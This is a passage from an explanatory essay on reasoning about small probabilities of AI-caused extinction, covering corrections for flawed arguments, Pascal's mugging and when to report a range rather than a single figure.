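The correction barely affects the invented estimate. If the chemist's refutation has a 5% chance of being wrong, the exotic mechanism keeps about a twentieth of its 2% share, and the total is 2.505% instead of 2.5%. Ord and colleagues say that the correction matters mainly when the calculated probability is very low and the stakes are very high. A small chance of error makes little difference to a risk that is already 10%.

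The chance that an argument is unsound sets a rough limit on how confident a sceptic can be that AI won't cause extinction by any means. Suppose he has an argument that extinction from AI is impossible, thinks the argument is 95% likely to be sound, and would put the risk at 1% if it weren't. His credence should be 0.05 × 0.01, or one in 2,000. To reach one in a billion, he would need an argument far more reliable than any in this debate, or a very low starting estimate. He can be much more confident that a single exotic mechanism won't cause extinction, because he would probably think it unlikely even without the argument.

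The same formula lowers very high estimates. For example, an argument might imply a 95% chance of extinction. If there is a 20% chance that the argument is flawed, and the risk would be 5% in that case, the corrected estimate is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.05, or 77%.

The probability of disaster if the argument fails is the hardest number to supply, and Ord and colleagues admit that people often have very little idea what it should be. Choosing one in 1,000, as in the example, is much the same kind of judgement as choosing the size of a catch-all. The formula can therefore show that an estimate of one in a billion is too confident, but it can't establish that one in a million is right.

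### Pascal's mugging

If a small chance of error can never be removed, it may seem that a big enough threat should always decide what we do, however unlikely it is. Yudkowsky named this problem Pascal's mugging in 2007. A stranger asks you for £10 and promises to use magic powers to save a quadrillion lives. You give this a probability of one in a trillion. The expected number of lives saved is then 1,000, which is worth far more than £10. If you lower the probability, the stranger can promise more lives.

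Most people think you should keep your money, but philosophers disagree about why. One proposal limits how good or bad an outcome can count as being, so the stranger can't keep raising the stakes. But near that limit, saving another billion lives counts for almost nothing.

Another approach is to ignore any probability below some threshold, but a person can divide a substantial risk into pieces that each fall below it. The chance of dying on a single car journey is tiny, and someone who ignored it every time would never wear a seat belt. The threshold has to apply to the total risk over a lifetime, but it isn't clear which risks to count in that total.

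A third approach is to assign the stranger's promise a lower probability the more lives it involves. The economist Robin Hanson suggested that very few people can be in a position to decide the fate of a vast number of others, so a claim to be one of them should start with a correspondingly tiny probability. If the probability falls as fast as the number of lives rises, the stranger gains nothing by promising more. Critics reply that this can make people too slow to believe good evidence when they really are in such a position.

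Ord and colleagues discuss a similar worry about their own argument, which is that it might seem to forbid dropping a pencil, since nobody can prove that this won't destroy the world. They answer that there is no plausible way for a falling pencil to do this, so *not* dropping it seems just as likely to destroy the world, and the two risks cancel out. The stranger's promise may be similar, since he could just as easily have powers that he would use to punish people who paid. The reply is weaker when there is some reason to think one choice is more likely to lead to disaster than the other. Some philosophers accept the uncomfortable conclusion that you should pay the stranger.

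Someone whose total is 2.6% needs none of these proposals. That is about the chance of a ball landing on a chosen number on an American roulette wheel, and people take precautions against much smaller risks. With eight billion people alive, the expected loss is about 200 million lives, not counting future generations. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which argues that a warning of an enormous disaster deserves attention even at a fairly low probability, likewise replies that the probabilities people claim for AI disaster are "very far from tiny".

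The reply depends on having good reasons for an estimate of several per cent. The stranger could also claim a 5% chance that his powers are real, and you would still be right to keep your money. A critic who thinks people got their estimates from stories can say that the argument about AI is still a mugging, even with estimates this large. The dispute is then about the premises, such as whether a hostile and unconstrained AI is 5% likely, and the size of the stakes can't settle it.

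Pascal's mugging can also return when someone decides what to do. A 2.6% risk of extinction doesn't mean that a particular donation has a 2.6% chance of preventing it. If £10 lowers the risk by one part in a trillion, and the donor justifies it by counting trillions of future people, the donor is again multiplying a tiny probability by a vast number. A government that could lower the risk from 2.6% to 2.0% wouldn't have this problem. Likewise, a defence against a single exotic mechanism may lower the risk by much less than that mechanism's probability. The invented estimate gives the mechanism 0.1%, which is small but not absurd, yet the defence might save almost nobody if the AI would switch to another route.

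### When to give a range, or no number

The 2.6% figure looks more exact than its inputs. Suppose the reader thinks the chance of a hostile, unconstrained AI could reasonably be anywhere from 1% to 20%, and the share for unlisted methods from 5% to 50%. If she leaves the other shares alone, her total could be as low as 0.4% or as high as 16%. Other people would learn much more about what she knows from that range than from "2.6%". She should also say which input makes the range so wide. Here it is mostly the chance of such an AI, which changes the total by a factor of 20, while the share for unlisted methods changes it by a factor of about two.

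As with the bicycle insurance, a range is enough to make a decision if every value in it leads to the same choice. *Big Bang, Low Bar* points out that the engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986 had no large statistical trials to rely on.

If the decision does depend on the estimate, it can help to work backwards from the decision. Suppose the reader would support a costly safety rule only if the total were at least 2%, and is content with her other inputs. The listed methods give 0.05 × 0.32, or 1.6%. For the total to reach 2%, the unlisted methods need a share of at least 8%. She only has to judge whether the share is that high, not whether it is 15% or 25%, and she can ask how a longer search by better-qualified people would change that judgement.

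Giving no number is better when the answer comes almost entirely from a catch-all category whose probability nobody knows how to estimate, when it changes a thousandfold if someone asks for "1 in X" instead of a percentage, or when readers will quote it without its conditions. The author can still say which mechanisms seem more likely than others, as Barnard's point allows, and which discovery would change the ranking. In the invented estimate, the author could reasonably say that the exotic mechanism is much less likely than the familiar means, that its failure would hardly affect the total unless other methods failed with it, and that nobody has a good way to measure the rest.
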